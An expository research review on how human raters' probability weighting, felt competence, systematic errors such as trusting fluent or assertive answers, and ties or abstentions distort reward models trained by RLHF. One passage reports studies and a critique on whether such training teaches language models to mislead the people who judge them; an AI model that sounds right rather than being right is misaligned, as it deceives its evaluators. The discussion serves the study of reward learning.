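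Insensitivity means that a person's weights respond too little to differences in probability. Suppose a rater's weight for any chance p between 0 and 100% is 0.2 + 0.6p. She treats 90% as 0.74, 70% as 0.62, 30% as 0.38 and 10% as 0.26. Her weights for an event and its opposite always add up to 1, so she has no general dislike of the source, but she reacts much less than she should when a chance rises from 30% to 70%. By the definitions in many earlier papers, she would count as neutral about such a source. Baillon and colleagues call people neutral only if they treat the source's probabilities exactly like known odds. They regard dislike as motivational and insensitivity as cognitive, because insensitivity grows with the vagueness of the information and also depends on a person's cognitive ability.

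Disliking uncertainty about a subject and being insensitive to differences in probability affect a reward model differently. A rater who dislikes uncertainty about tax will lean towards the cautious answer in every tax pair. A rater who is insensitive to probability will be too cautious about answers that are probably right and too generous to those that are unlikely to be right. If she thinks an aggressive deduction has a 10% chance of surviving an audit but weights it as 26%, she will be more willing to favour it than she would be if she knew more about tax.

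### Measured differences between sources

Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues (2010), in *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty*, measured source functions first for two boxes of eight balls. The known box held one ball of each of eight colors. In the unknown box some colors might appear several times and others not at all. Sixty-seven students chose between bets that paid €25 and a rising series of sure amounts, and the amount at which a student switched showed what the bet was worth to them. Each student played one choice for real. These were the median weights:

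| Winning colors out of 8 | Probability | Weight, known box | Weight, unknown box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The gap is statistically clear only for chances above 50%. The students disliked the unknown box more and were also less sensitive to its probabilities. Both tendencies lower the weight given to a high probability, but one lowers and the other raises the weight given to a low probability, so they roughly cancel out there.

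Abdellaoui and colleagues also estimated how much the students valued different amounts of money for each box, and found no difference between the boxes. This is the best direct evidence that changing the source can change the weights without changing values, though the study only measured how students valued small cash prizes.

Their second experiment used everyday events. Sixty-two students bet on the French stock index, the temperature in Paris and the temperature in a remote country, all on a day about three months away. The researchers inferred each student's probabilities from choices between bets, without asking the student to state them. For Paris, they found the temperature at which a student was equally willing to bet on a warmer day or a colder one, which makes each side 50% likely for that student. They then split each half in the same way, and so on. For the resulting events,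 they asked what sure amount was as good as a €1,000 bet on each. Half of the students knew that one of them would play a choice for real.

Those students favored known odds. The straight lines that Abdellaoui and colleagues fitted to the group's average weights imply that a 70% chance had a weight of about 0.70 when the odds were known, 0.63 for the temperature in Paris, 0.61 for the foreign temperature and 0.59 for the stock index. Differences among the three everyday sources were small, and the only statistically significant one was a preference for Paris over the foreign country when the chance of winning was below 50%. The students who made hypothetical choices showed no significant differences between any of the sources.

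Individuals can differ a lot from the average. One student thought so hard about the questions that his interview took almost two hours. According to the curves fitted to his choices, he gave a 70% chance a weight of 0.52 when the odds were known, 0.47 for the temperature in Paris, 0.38 for the stock index and 0.26 for the foreign temperature. In the Dutch survey that Knowledge at Wharton describes, about 58% of respondents were averse to ambiguity and 30% sought it out, so a correction that assumes aversion would be wrong for a large minority.

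Abdellaoui and colleagues didn't ask whether students in Paris felt they knew their own weather, though they presumably do. Baars and Goedde-Menke (2022), in *Ignorance illusion in decisions under risk*, measured felt competence directly, using games in which knowledge is useless. They offered 297 students at a German university bets on a ticket lottery, roulette and craps, a dice game that few Germans know. Every bet paid 100 units of play money, later converted to euros, and the students saw the exact chance of winning. Each student rated on a seven-point scale how much they considered themselves an expert in each game.

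Students who rated themselves 4 or higher gave a 90% chance a median value of 90 units, while the rest gave it 85. For a 1% chance the medians were 3 and 5, and for a 40% chance both were 40. So the students who felt less expert were less sensitive to the odds, and didn't simply dislike the game. Baars and Goedde-Menke also found this pattern when they compared the same student across games, so it can't come only from differences between people. Knowing the rules made less difference than feeling knowledgeable about them. Students who were confident in wrong answers about the rules weighted the odds slightly more accurately than students who were unsure of right answers, although that result is statistically weak.

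The students knew the exact odds, so misreported beliefs are not a plausible explanation here, though they might be for Heath and Tversky's bets. In a second experiment, Baars and Goedde-Menke told people that expertise should not affect their decision, and the gap between self-described experts and others disappeared. This suggests that people apply a habit that makes sense elsewhere, and that a single sentence of instruction may be enough to stop them. The effect was modest. The median fitted functions give a 70% chance a weight of about 0.66 for self-described experts and 0.62 for the others, and only 12% of the observations came from self-described experts.

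### A specific answer and a hedged one

Suppose the cook compares a specific answer with a hedged one, first in cooking and then in tax. In both domains, the specific answer is worth 100 to the asker if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and she thinks it has a 0.7 chance of being right. The hedged answer is worth 60 for certain. She gives the 0.7 chance a weight of 0.75 in cooking, where she feels competent, and 0.50 in tax.

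| | Specific answer | Hedged answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, cooking pair | 0.75 × 100 = 75 | 60 | Specific |
| Cook, tax pair | 0.50 × 100 = 50 | 60 | Hedged |
| Expected value, either pair | 0.70 × 100 = 70 | 60 | Specific |

Her values and beliefs are the same in both rows. A learner that assumes people follow expected value predicts the specific answer both times, because 70 is more than 60. When the cook picks the hedged tax answer, a learner that takes the probability as given can only change its estimate of her values. It could infer that the hedged answer is worth more than 70 to her, or it could keep the 60 and infer that a wrong answer is worth less than −33, since 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 33 is about 60. Either way, it infers a preference for hedging or a strong aversion to mistakes that she doesn't have.

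Treating the choice as noise doesn't work either. Suppose every 10 points of difference count as 1 in the Bradley-Terry formula. The cook then picks the specific cooking answer with probability σ(1.5), or 82%, and the specific tax answer with probability σ(−1), or 27%. If the specific tax answer really is better by 10 points, the formula predicts that she picks it more than half the time at any positive precision, however low. The learner therefore fits a difference of −10 for the tax pair, where expected value gives +10, and wrongly infers that she has a 20-point taste for hedging. In cooking, it wrongly infers a 5-point taste for being specific.

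An ordinary reward model doesn't calculate these expected values, but an AI system trained on the cook's choices would still hedge with the freelance designer, even when the specific answer had the higher expected value for him.

As with precision, more comparisons of the same kind would not help, because her choice depends only on the weight multiplied by the value. A weight of 0.50 on an answer worth 100 gives the same result as a weight of 0.625 on an answer worth 80. The two come apart if someone tells her whether the specific answer is correct. Every source function gives certainty a weight of 1, so once she knows the answer is right she compares 100 with 60, in tax as in cooking. That is expensive, since it takes a tax adviser, but a modest number of checked pairs could show how large the distortion is. (Whether her caution in the dark is itself something she values is a separate question,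 for a later section.)

The gap of 0.25 between the cook's two weights is larger than most measured averages. With the weights of 0.66 and 0.62 from the German games, she would choose the specific answer in both domains, and her choices would differ only if the hedged answer were worth between 62 and 66. The Paris student's weights differed by 0.21 between two kinds of weather, so large gaps occur in individuals. The people in these studies were all betting for money of their own, but a rater normally neither wins nor loses by what happens to the user, so the cook's weights could be flatter or steeper.

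### Learning the risk attitude along with the reward

A learner could instead estimate both how a person weights probabilities and what the person values. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, built such a learner for a robot that moves among pedestrians. They used cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992 to describe how people actually choose between gambles.

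The theory first measures each outcome as a gain or loss x from a reference point, and values it as

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^η for losses

With the parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated (α and η of 0.88, λ of 2.25), a gain of 10 counts as about 7.6 and a loss of 10 as about −17. This is loss aversion. A weighting function then distorts the probabilities:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

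If γ is 1, each weight equals the actual probability. At 0.61, one of the values Tung and colleagues used, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 8%.

"Cumulative" refers to how the theory assigns these weights across several outcomes. For gains, it ranks the outcomes from best to worst. The best outcome gets w(p₁), the second gets w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁), and so on. For losses, it starts from the worst outcome. Rare extremes at both ends gain weight, and outcomes in the middle lose it. An action's value is the sum of each outcome's v times its weight. Tung and colleagues put the difference between two actions' values into the Bradley-Terry formula, where a standard learner would use the difference in expected utility.

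In their simulation the robot could take seven actions, such as stopping, slowing down or turning left. For each action in each scene they ran 50 simulations of what the pedestrians might do, and recorded the robot's progress and smoothness, any collisions, how close it came to anyone, and how far people had to step aside. Artificial raters with known values then compared pairs of actions. Some raters followed expected utility, and others followed prospect theory, with either Tversky and Kahneman's parameters or stronger ones. They then tried to recover the raters' values with two learners, a standard one based on expected utility and one that also fitted the parameters of prospect theory.

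The test measured regret, the value lost when the learner rather than the rater picks the action in a new scene. When the raters followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily as it received more comparisons, while the standard learner's stayed higher. The standard learner did better when the raters followed expected utility, because the prospect-theory learner's extra parameters only created more room for error.

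A learner should be expected to do well when the rater is built from the learner's own assumptions, and Tung and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. Regret measures how good the learner's choices are, so it is only indirect evidence that the learner separated values from risk attitude. Each artificial rater also had one risk attitude for everything, whereas the cook would need a different weighting function for each domain. Finally, the learner could use 50 simulated outcomes for every action. Nothing comparable exists for a paragraph of tax advice, where the developer would first have to find out how likely the rater thinks the advice is to be right.

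### What raters believe about the AI

A rater may also prefer the cautious option because she doubts the AI system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road well away from it. The cliff road is better if the car will drive perfectly, but a car that copies the demonstration badly or makes a mistake later may go over the edge. A rater who wrongly assumes perfect driving will choose the video of the cliff road, and training on her choice could produce a car that falls off.

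Earlier models of such comparisons left this belief out. The simplest adds up the rewards visible in each clip. A later one scores each action by its advantage, which is how much better things go in the long run if the agent takes that action now than if it simply follows its usual policy, and assumes that the agent will behave optimally afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues replace the optimal agent with the one the rater has in mind:

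P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(β(G₁ − G₂))

G is the sum of the advantages of the actions in a clip, with later actions weighted somewhat less. The rater calculates those advantages based on how she expects the agent to behave. β is again a precision parameter. In a minimal version of the cliff, the safe action earns nothing, and after the risky action the agent either wins or loses the same amount. The rater should prefer the risky action only if she believes the agent will win more than half the time.

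According to Dandekar and colleagues, raters should consider what the agent will be able to do after training on their comparisons. They usually shouldn't assume it will behave perfectly, because that requires an agent capable of perfect behavior and comparisons that are plentiful and free of error. The researchers tested this in a grid of 49 squares with a goal worth 200 points and two cliff squares worth −200. The agent moved at random part of the time, and simulated raters held different beliefs about how often (the noise level). When the agent made no random moves, raters who knew this produced an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 for raters who assumed a noise level of 0.5. When the noise level was 0.5, raters who knew this produced −7.36, compared with −8.45 for raters who assumed no random moves. But at a noise level of 0.1, raters who assumed no random moves did better than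 those who knew the true level, at 3.11 against 1.47.

To test whether beliefs like these affect real people, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants for a study with a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched a video of the car obeying the rules and overtaking safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving along the same route. In each pair, one car saved time, for example by overtaking a slow vehicle, and the other cautiously stayed behind.

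After attention checks and a few random deletions to equalize the groups, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crashes chose the safer driving more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which means that if you draw one person from each of these two groups, the probability that the one who saw the crashes is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the other is. Dandekar and colleagues call this a small effect. The group that saw no video fell in between and did not differ significantly from either.

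Dandekar and colleagues counted only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence, reasoning that low confidence on online platforms often means someone has stopped paying attention. This may filter out inattentive participants, but it also discards people who were torn. A harder problem is that a video of a crash might make accidents in general feel more vivid, leading people to give more weight to a rare disaster without changing their opinion of the car. To partly address this, the researchers asked participants which skills the car still needed to learn and had GPT-4 score the replies. The scores showed a lower opinion of the car's safety among those who had seen it crash. So the video did change beliefs about the car, though it may have had other effects too.

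A belief about the car is different from a feeling about one's own knowledge. Most of the participants had been driving for years, and the videos gave them no reason to feel less competent to judge driving. Similarly, the cook could feel competent at braising and still choose the cautious recipe because she expects the AI system to get cooking times wrong. Or she could trust the system completely on tax and choose the hedged answer because she doubts her own knowledge of the subject. Her comparisons might look identical in the two cases, but the remedies differ. Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing raters a representative sample of what the system currently does, and warn that a flattering selection would be manipulation. A representative sample would correct the cook's opinion of the system's recipes, but it would not make her feel more competent in tax, and a developer could mistake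 her remaining caution for distrust of the system.

Raters who feel ignorant of a subject may well assume that the AI system is weak there too, so the feeling and the belief are probably correlated in ordinary data. An experiment could separate them by varying what raters learn about the system independently of what they hear about how their own knowledge compares with others', for instance by telling half of them that other raters know the subject better. Dandekar and colleagues varied only what raters learned about the system.

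## Random and systematic errors when raters lack knowledge

When the cook chose between a specific and a hedged tax answer, she had an opinion about how likely the specific one was to be right. Often a rater has no such opinion. She reads two answers about home offices, can't tell which one states the rule correctly, and still has to pick one. She may choose more or less at random, which produces random error, or she may go by something she can judge, such as which answer reads better, which produces systematic error.

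### Random error

Suppose one answer deserves a score 2 points higher than the other. Raters with precision β = 1 pick the better answer 88% of the time (σ(2)). Raters who know little about the subject might have β = 0.25, and they pick it 62% of the time (σ(0.5)). Training a reward model on their choices with β set to 1 for everyone gives an estimated gap of 0.5 points, a quarter of the true gap.

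The reward model still ranks the two answers correctly, but the subject counts for less in training, as tax did with the cook.

Adding raters makes the majority's ranking more reliable, but the fitted gap stays at 0.5 however many there are. If five such raters judge the pair independently, the majority is right 72% of the time. With 25 raters it is right about 90% of the time, and with 101 about 99%.

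Nishimori et al. (2026), in *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, proved that a certain family of training objectives yields rewards that rank answers correctly despite noisy labels, and that correct ranking is enough for training to improve the AI system. Random errors can leave the ranking intact because they can shrink majorities without reversing them. For example, if 30% of all labels flip at random, an 88% majority falls to 65% and a 60% majority falls to 54%, but no majority becomes a minority.

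Noise still harms performance considerably when each pair has only a few ratings. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that 10 percentage points more noise can lower a trained system's win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer its answers, by as much as 30 points. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2026) describes how performance on new prompts declines as the noise rate rises, and how the decline depends on the type of noise and the number of samples.

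### Systematic error

Suppose the more accurate answer scores 2 points higher on accuracy but 1 point lower on fluency. A rater who can judge both qualities sees a net lead of 1 and picks the more accurate answer 73% of the time. A rater who can hardly judge accuracy might give it a weight of only 0.25 while giving fluency full weight. For her, the more accurate answer's net lead is 0.25 × 2 − 1 = −0.5, so she picks it only 38% of the time. A reward model trained on her choices would score the less accurate answer half a point higher.

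This rater may care about accuracy as much as anyone, but she gives it little weight because she can't judge it. The table compares her with a fully informed rater and with one who makes only random errors, for three pairs of answers that each have an accuracy gap of 2. Each figure is the share of choices that go to the more accurate answer.

| Fluency of the more accurate answer | Informed rater | Random error (β = 0.25) | Leans on fluency |
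|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 88% | 62% | 62% |
| 1 point higher | 95% | 68% | 82% |
| 1 point lower | 73% | 56% | 38% |

When the two answers are equally fluent, the two uninformed raters behave identically. A rater who can't judge accuracy guesses, and so makes random errors, when the answers are otherwise alike, but she makes systematic errors when they differ in something she can see, such as fluency. The type of error therefore depends on the pair of answers as well as on the rater.

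A developer who only counts how often each rater is right would also see little difference between them. If the three kinds of pair are equally common, the rater with random errors is right 62% of the time, and the one who relies on fluency is right 61% of the time.

Adding more raters who rely on fluency makes the majority vote less accurate. In the last row of the table, the majority vote would be right only about 10% of the time with 25 such raters, and about 1% of the time with 101. Including informed raters helps, but the accurate answer gets most of the choices only if they make up more than about a third of the pool.

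Systematic error also spreads more easily from one prompt to another. Raters' random mistakes about tax mostly cancel over thousands of prompts, but a consistent preference for fluent answers does not. Fluency is easy for a language model to detect, so a reward model can learn this preference from tax questions and apply it to recipes.

Raters who can't judge whether an answer is correct may rely on cues other than fluency. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, note that learned rewards often put more weight on an answer's length, or on its agreement with the user, than on its correctness. They attribute much of this to raters who can't judge the answers accurately because of gaps in knowledge, limited resources or cognitive biases. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *Position*, cite a related finding from sixty years of behavioral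 science: people asked for an opinion they don't hold often construct one on the spot from cues in the question or its setting.

Raters can also choose answers that fit what they already believe. Suppose the man who listens to finance podcasts is convinced that a freelancer who works at home may deduct the whole rent. He picks whichever answer matches this belief, and would pick it again next week. Showing raters the same pair twice would expose one who guesses, but it would make this man look reliable.

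Felt competence might influence which kind of error a rater makes. The podcast listener feels well informed, so he sees no reason to look up the rule. The cook knows she doesn't know it, and might search for it, guess, or pick the answer that sounds more careful. These are guesses, and testing them would require measuring felt competence and accuracy in the same people.

### What crowdworkers miss in assertive answers

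Researchers can detect systematic error by changing how an answer sounds and checking whether raters' judgments of its content also change. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) did this with crowdworkers in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, after a first experiment on what an overall quality score captures.

In the first experiment, one group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A different group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as a factual mistake, a contradiction or a refusal to do a reasonable task. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusals lowered it most, much more than factual errors or passages that misrepresented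 the request.

That result is ambiguous on its own. People may mind a small factual slip in a product description less than getting no description at all, in which case the low weight would reflect their values. But the error marks came from crowdworkers, who agreed with each other less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). If the marks for factual errors were often wrong, the estimated weight would be too low even if the people scoring quality cared a great deal about facts.

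To check that crowdworkers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues included some texts that came from the right model but answered a different request. Crowdworkers scored these lower than the other text in the pair more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked these texts as having more factual errors, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first, which then influences how they judge each particular error.

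In the second experiment, the models received hidden instructions to write either as if they were very knowledgeable or in a cautious and uncertain way, and other instructions to use complex or childlike language. Crowdworkers again judged the 1,500 resulting texts. Because tone might also affect how many mistakes a model makes, the researchers carefully marked 300 examples for each kind of error and used their own marks as an estimate of the truth.

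Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers. They missed more errors when the text was assertive and fewer when it was hesitant. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in hesitant texts than in texts written without instructions about tone, while the researchers found fewer. Hesitant texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowdworkers seem to have judged accuracy by assertiveness, much as other raters judge it by fluency.

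Unlike assertiveness, complex language hardly changed the crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors, although the researchers found fewer errors in complex texts. So not every sign of learning misleads crowdworkers, at least when they are asked directly about facts. But their overall quality scores rose with both assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68) and complexity (0.53), though assertive answers may have been better in other ways.

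Hosking and colleagues were right to put "expert" in quotation marks when describing themselves. They were language researchers judging how-to guides and news summaries, and they may have differed from the crowdworkers in care rather than knowledge, since checking a fact takes much more effort than noticing a refusal. The experiment shows that ordinary raters miss more errors when the writing is assertive, but it doesn't establish how much of this is due to low expertise, and it didn't measure felt competence. A more direct test would ask the cook to look for errors in assertive and hesitant answers about both braising and tax.

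The researchers also looked for signs that training passes the bias on. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, wrote more assertively than the other models at the same level of perceived quality. The researchers call this result preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways. They did not train a reward model on the crowdworkers' scores, which would have tested this directly.

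A stronger claim is that such training teaches AI systems to mislead the people who judge them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (ICLR 2025) reported experiments supporting this claim. A 2026 critique in ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attributed a significant part of those findings to major bugs in the training setup. With the bugs fixed in one of the experiments, it found no evidence for the claim. The critique still accepts that training a system to please raters gives it an incentive to mislead them. That incentive follows from the arithmetic above, since a system rewarded for sounding right will learn to sound right. It is less clear how much the incentive has changed real systems.

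### What disagreement can reveal

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, and that agreement among OpenAI's raters was about 73%. If the Anthropic researchers had always been right, the crowdworkers would have been right 63% of the time, close to the 62% of a rater with a β of 0.25. But the researchers surely made mistakes too, and some of the pairs may have had no right answer. *Diverging Preferences* (2025) found that raters often disagree over features such as response style, and that ordinary reward models fail to account for such disagreement. The 63% figure does not measure what the crowdworkers knew or how competent they felt.

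Wang, Zheng and colleagues also looked for bad labels in Anthropic's public dataset. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders, then averaged how much higher the models scored the chosen answer than the rejected one for each pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning the models scored the rejected answer higher on average even though they had been trained on the rater's choice. In one such pair, which answered a question about how to study efficiently for a test, the rater had chosen "That's a tough one" over a full paragraph of sensible advice.

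The researchers then had GPT-4 judge a separate set of pairs. It agreed with the human label on 96% of the 500 pairs where the models most strongly favored the rater's choice, 54% of those where the average was near zero, and 16% of the 500 where the models most strongly favored the other response. They also trained new reward models on one slice of the data at a time. Training on the 20% of pairs with the lowest averages made a reward model worse, and training on the next 20% left it at about chance. Most of the benefit came from the remaining 60%.

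This method catches choices that go against the pattern in the data, as random slips usually do. It can't catch an error that most raters share, because the ten models learn that error as part of the pattern. If most raters prefer the more assertive tax answer, the models will score it higher, and the correct choices will look like mistakes. GPT-4's labels are a useful check only where they don't share the raters' bias. Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that the pairs with the strongest preferences may contain simple patterns that teach a model superficial features, and training on the top tenth of the data alone did not produce the best reward model.

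### Accounting for unreliable comparisons

Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan propose adjusting the Bradley-Terry model of choice for how well a rater's feedback is expected to match the rater's true values or preferences. When they tested this in a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to important qualities such as factual accuracy than models produced by existing methods did. The adjustment uses expected reliability, which is close to expertise, and doesn't require raters to say how competent they feel.

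A simple version would let β vary with the rater and the pair, as Daniels-Koch and Freedman did. This corrects random error, because a learner that knows β is 0.25 for the tax pair infers a reward gap of 2 from a 62% preference rate.

Knowing β does not correct a systematic error using the affected pair alone, so the correction has to come from other comparisons. If the accurate answer wins 38% of the time, a learner that divides the log-odds by a β of 0.25 estimates a reward gap of −2, which is further from the truth than the −0.5 it would have estimated without dividing.

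Suppose a reward model scores answers by adding up accuracy and fluency, each multiplied by a weight that training has to find, and that the true weights are both 1. Half of the comparisons are about cooking, where the raters can judge both qualities. The other half are about tax, where they give accuracy only a quarter of its proper weight. Ordinary training compromises between the two halves and arrives at weights of about 0.63 for accuracy and 1 for fluency. With a β of 0.25 for the tax comparisons, the learner expects those choices to be only loosely related to quality, so they have less influence on the weights. It arrives at about 1 for accuracy and 1.18 for fluency. (These figures assume that the differences between answers are small and that accuracy and fluency vary independently.)

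In the tax pair where the accurate answer is less fluent, the accurate answer is actually 1 point better. Ordinary training would score it 0.25 points higher than the other answer, and corrected training would score it 0.82 points higher. All of the improvement comes from the cooking comparisons. If every comparison were about tax, fluency would count four times as much as accuracy, with or without the correction. What the reward model learned about accurate recipes must also carry over to tax answers, which is hard unless the underlying language model already contains some knowledge of tax law.

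Singhal and colleagues present their method as a complement to three other approaches: asking raters only questions they can easily answer, giving them an AI assistant, and relying mainly on AI feedback with limited human supervision. They consider it unclear how practical and scalable these approaches are. But their own method requires an estimate of how reliable each comparison is likely to be, so if a developer mistook the podcast listener for a tax expert, the adjustment would give his errors more influence.

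*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Feedback* criticizes many other methods for handling noisy labels because they assume that errors are equally likely in every pair. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues instead let the probability of a flipped label depend on the pair. This assumption better fits the table above, where the rater who leans on fluency picks the less accurate answer 18% of the time in one pair and 62% in another.

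Some algorithms, such as *RE-PO* (2025), estimate the reliability of each rater or label from the data. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) goes further by estimating a table of errors for each rater that captures systematic mistakes. A table of how often a rater reports A when B is better can reveal a habit of favoring whichever answer comes first, but it would reveal a preference for fluent answers only if it also accounted for which answer was more fluent.

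Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) argue that treating all raters equally and filtering out the unreliable ones both fail when some raters systematically give incorrect preferences. In principle, a learner could reverse the choices of a rater who is wrong most of the time. But for the rater who relies on fluency, this would correct the pair in which the accurate answer is less fluent and introduce errors in the two she usually gets right.

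When comparisons are unreliable, developers may also get better results by using them to improve the example answers that a system learns to imitate than by training the system on the preferences directly. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) found this in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, which simulated poor supervision with small language models and with people working under time limits. A time limit makes people less accurate without changing what they know, so the experiment varied neither expertise nor felt competence. With more time, a hurried tax adviser might notice that an answer applies the wrong rule, but the cook might still not know which answer to choose.

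## Ties and abstentions

A "no preference" button would spare a rater who is a cook from guessing which of two tax answers is better. She would also press it for two braising recipes that give the same cooking time in different words. The two entries would look the same in the data, even though she knows the recipes are equally good and has no idea which tax answer is better.

### Four meanings of "no preference"

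Two recipes can also be equally bad, if both boil the beef hard for forty minutes, or they can be incomparable. If one makes a better braise but takes five hours, and the other makes a decent one in ninety minutes, a cook may understand both perfectly and still be unable to rank them.

| State | What it implies about the reward difference | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | About zero | Keep as a tie |
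| Equally bad | About zero | Keep as a tie, and find a better answer |
| Incomparable | No single number fits | Record the qualities separately |
| Unable to judge | Nothing | Treat as missing |

A small improvement can help distinguish equality from incomparability. If two recipes are exactly equal, adding a useful tip to one should make a cook prefer it, but if they are incomparable, the cook will probably still be undecided.

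Reward models learn only from differences between responses, so a tie between two excellent recipes gives them the same information as a tie between two terrible ones. The developer still needs to know when both are terrible, because neither should be used as an example of a good answer. Wang and colleagues removed a pair if any rater marked it "Neither response is valid". The ties in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) include cases where both responses were poor.

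*EditReward* (2025) addresses incomparability in a reward model for edited images. One image may follow the instruction better while the other looks better, so the researchers turned each such tie into two opposite comparisons, with each image winning one. If the model gives each image a single overall score, these comparisons push the two scores toward equality, as a tie would. The model can represent the trade-off only if it scores the two qualities separately.

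In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in three datasets were draws. Draws were hardly more common between closely rated models than between others, although rating systems borrowed from chess treat a draw as a sign that the players are equally strong. Among 3,000 questions rated by GPT-4.1, draws were 37% more likely when the question was rated very easy and 35% more likely when it was rated highly objective, presumably because both models often got such questions right. Ignoring draws when updating the models' ratings made those ratings slightly better at predicting later votes, including draws.

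Draws weren't more common on hard questions, which suggests that not many users chose a draw because they couldn't judge. But Arena users write their own questions, so they probably know more about the subject than a rater who is assigned questions.

### A model of ties

The Bradley-Terry formula leaves no room for a tie. Rao and Kupper added one in 1967. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, they reasoned that some judges can't perceive small differences, and that a judge declares a tie when the difference she perceives falls below a threshold, α (alpha):

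P(A over B) = σ(d − α)

P(B over A) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A over B) − P(B over A)

Here d is the reward difference, r_A − r_B. If α is 0, there are no ties and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Chen and colleagues set α to about 1.1, so two answers with equal rewards tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. If A's reward is 2 points higher, A wins 71% of the time, B wins 4%, and 25% are ties.

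Davidson proposed a different model in 1970, in which the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two answers' chances of winning. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes it as a two-step process in which the judge decides whether there is a tie and, if not, picks a winner. However, *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) found that Davidson's model fitted its data clearly worse than crude fixes such as dropping ties or counting each tie as half a win for each side.

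In both models, a tie is evidence that the difference is small, which is right for the cook's two recipes but wrong for her tax answers. Suppose one tax answer is better by 2 points and 100 raters judge the pair. Forty understand the rule and answer in the proportions above, and the other 60 press "no preference" because they can't judge. If the developer leaves out those 60, the best-fitting difference is 2, the correct value, but it falls to 0.62 if the developer enters them as ties and keeps α at 1.1. The reward model would then score the two answers as nearly equal.

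A separate threshold for tax would correct part of the error, because a higher threshold can account for the extra ties. If it were fitted to this pair alone, the estimate would rise back to 1.56. Recording "cannot judge" separately would avoid the problem.

### Abstention as missing data

Excluding the 60 raters works in the tax example because they would have chosen like the other 40 if they had known the rule. But it can badly skew the results when the people who abstain would have chosen differently from those who answered.

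Suppose 100 people compare a terse and a fuller answer about a drug's side effects. Forty are clinicians, 70% of whom prefer the terse answer, and 60 are patients, 20% of whom prefer it. If everyone states a preference, 28 clinicians and 12 patients favor the terse answer, or 40% of the group. If the developer lets raters abstain, 90% of the clinicians state a preference but only 30% of the patients do, because many patients feel that medical questions are for doctors.

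| | Raters | Who answer | Who favor the terse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 40 | 36 | 25.2 |
| Patients | 60 | 18 | 3.6 |
| Total | 100 | 54 | 28.8 (53% of those who answer) |

The abstentions change the majority even though no rater's preference has changed. In the Bradley-Terry model, the terse answer's reward relative to the fuller one rises from −0.41 to +0.13. Collecting more ratings in the same way would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number. The patients who abstained may well have been able to say which answer they would rather receive, in which case their low felt competence kept that information out of the data. A developer might have good reasons to give clinicians more influence over answers about drugs, but here the abstentions do so unintentionally.

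Dropping abstentions shrinks the dataset but doesn't bias it if a rater's decision to answer is unrelated to the choice she would have made. For example, if 54% of the clinicians and 54% of the patients had answered, the terse answer's share would have stayed at 40%. The remaining data are also unbiased if the groups abstain at different rates but have the same preferences, or if raters skip a pair because the page didn't load.

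When the groups do differ, the developer can weight them by their true sizes. Forty percent of the raters are clinicians and 60% are patients, so the corrected share is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20%, which is 40% again. This requires a record of who is a clinician and who is a patient, and within each group, the people who answer must have the same preferences as the people who don't.

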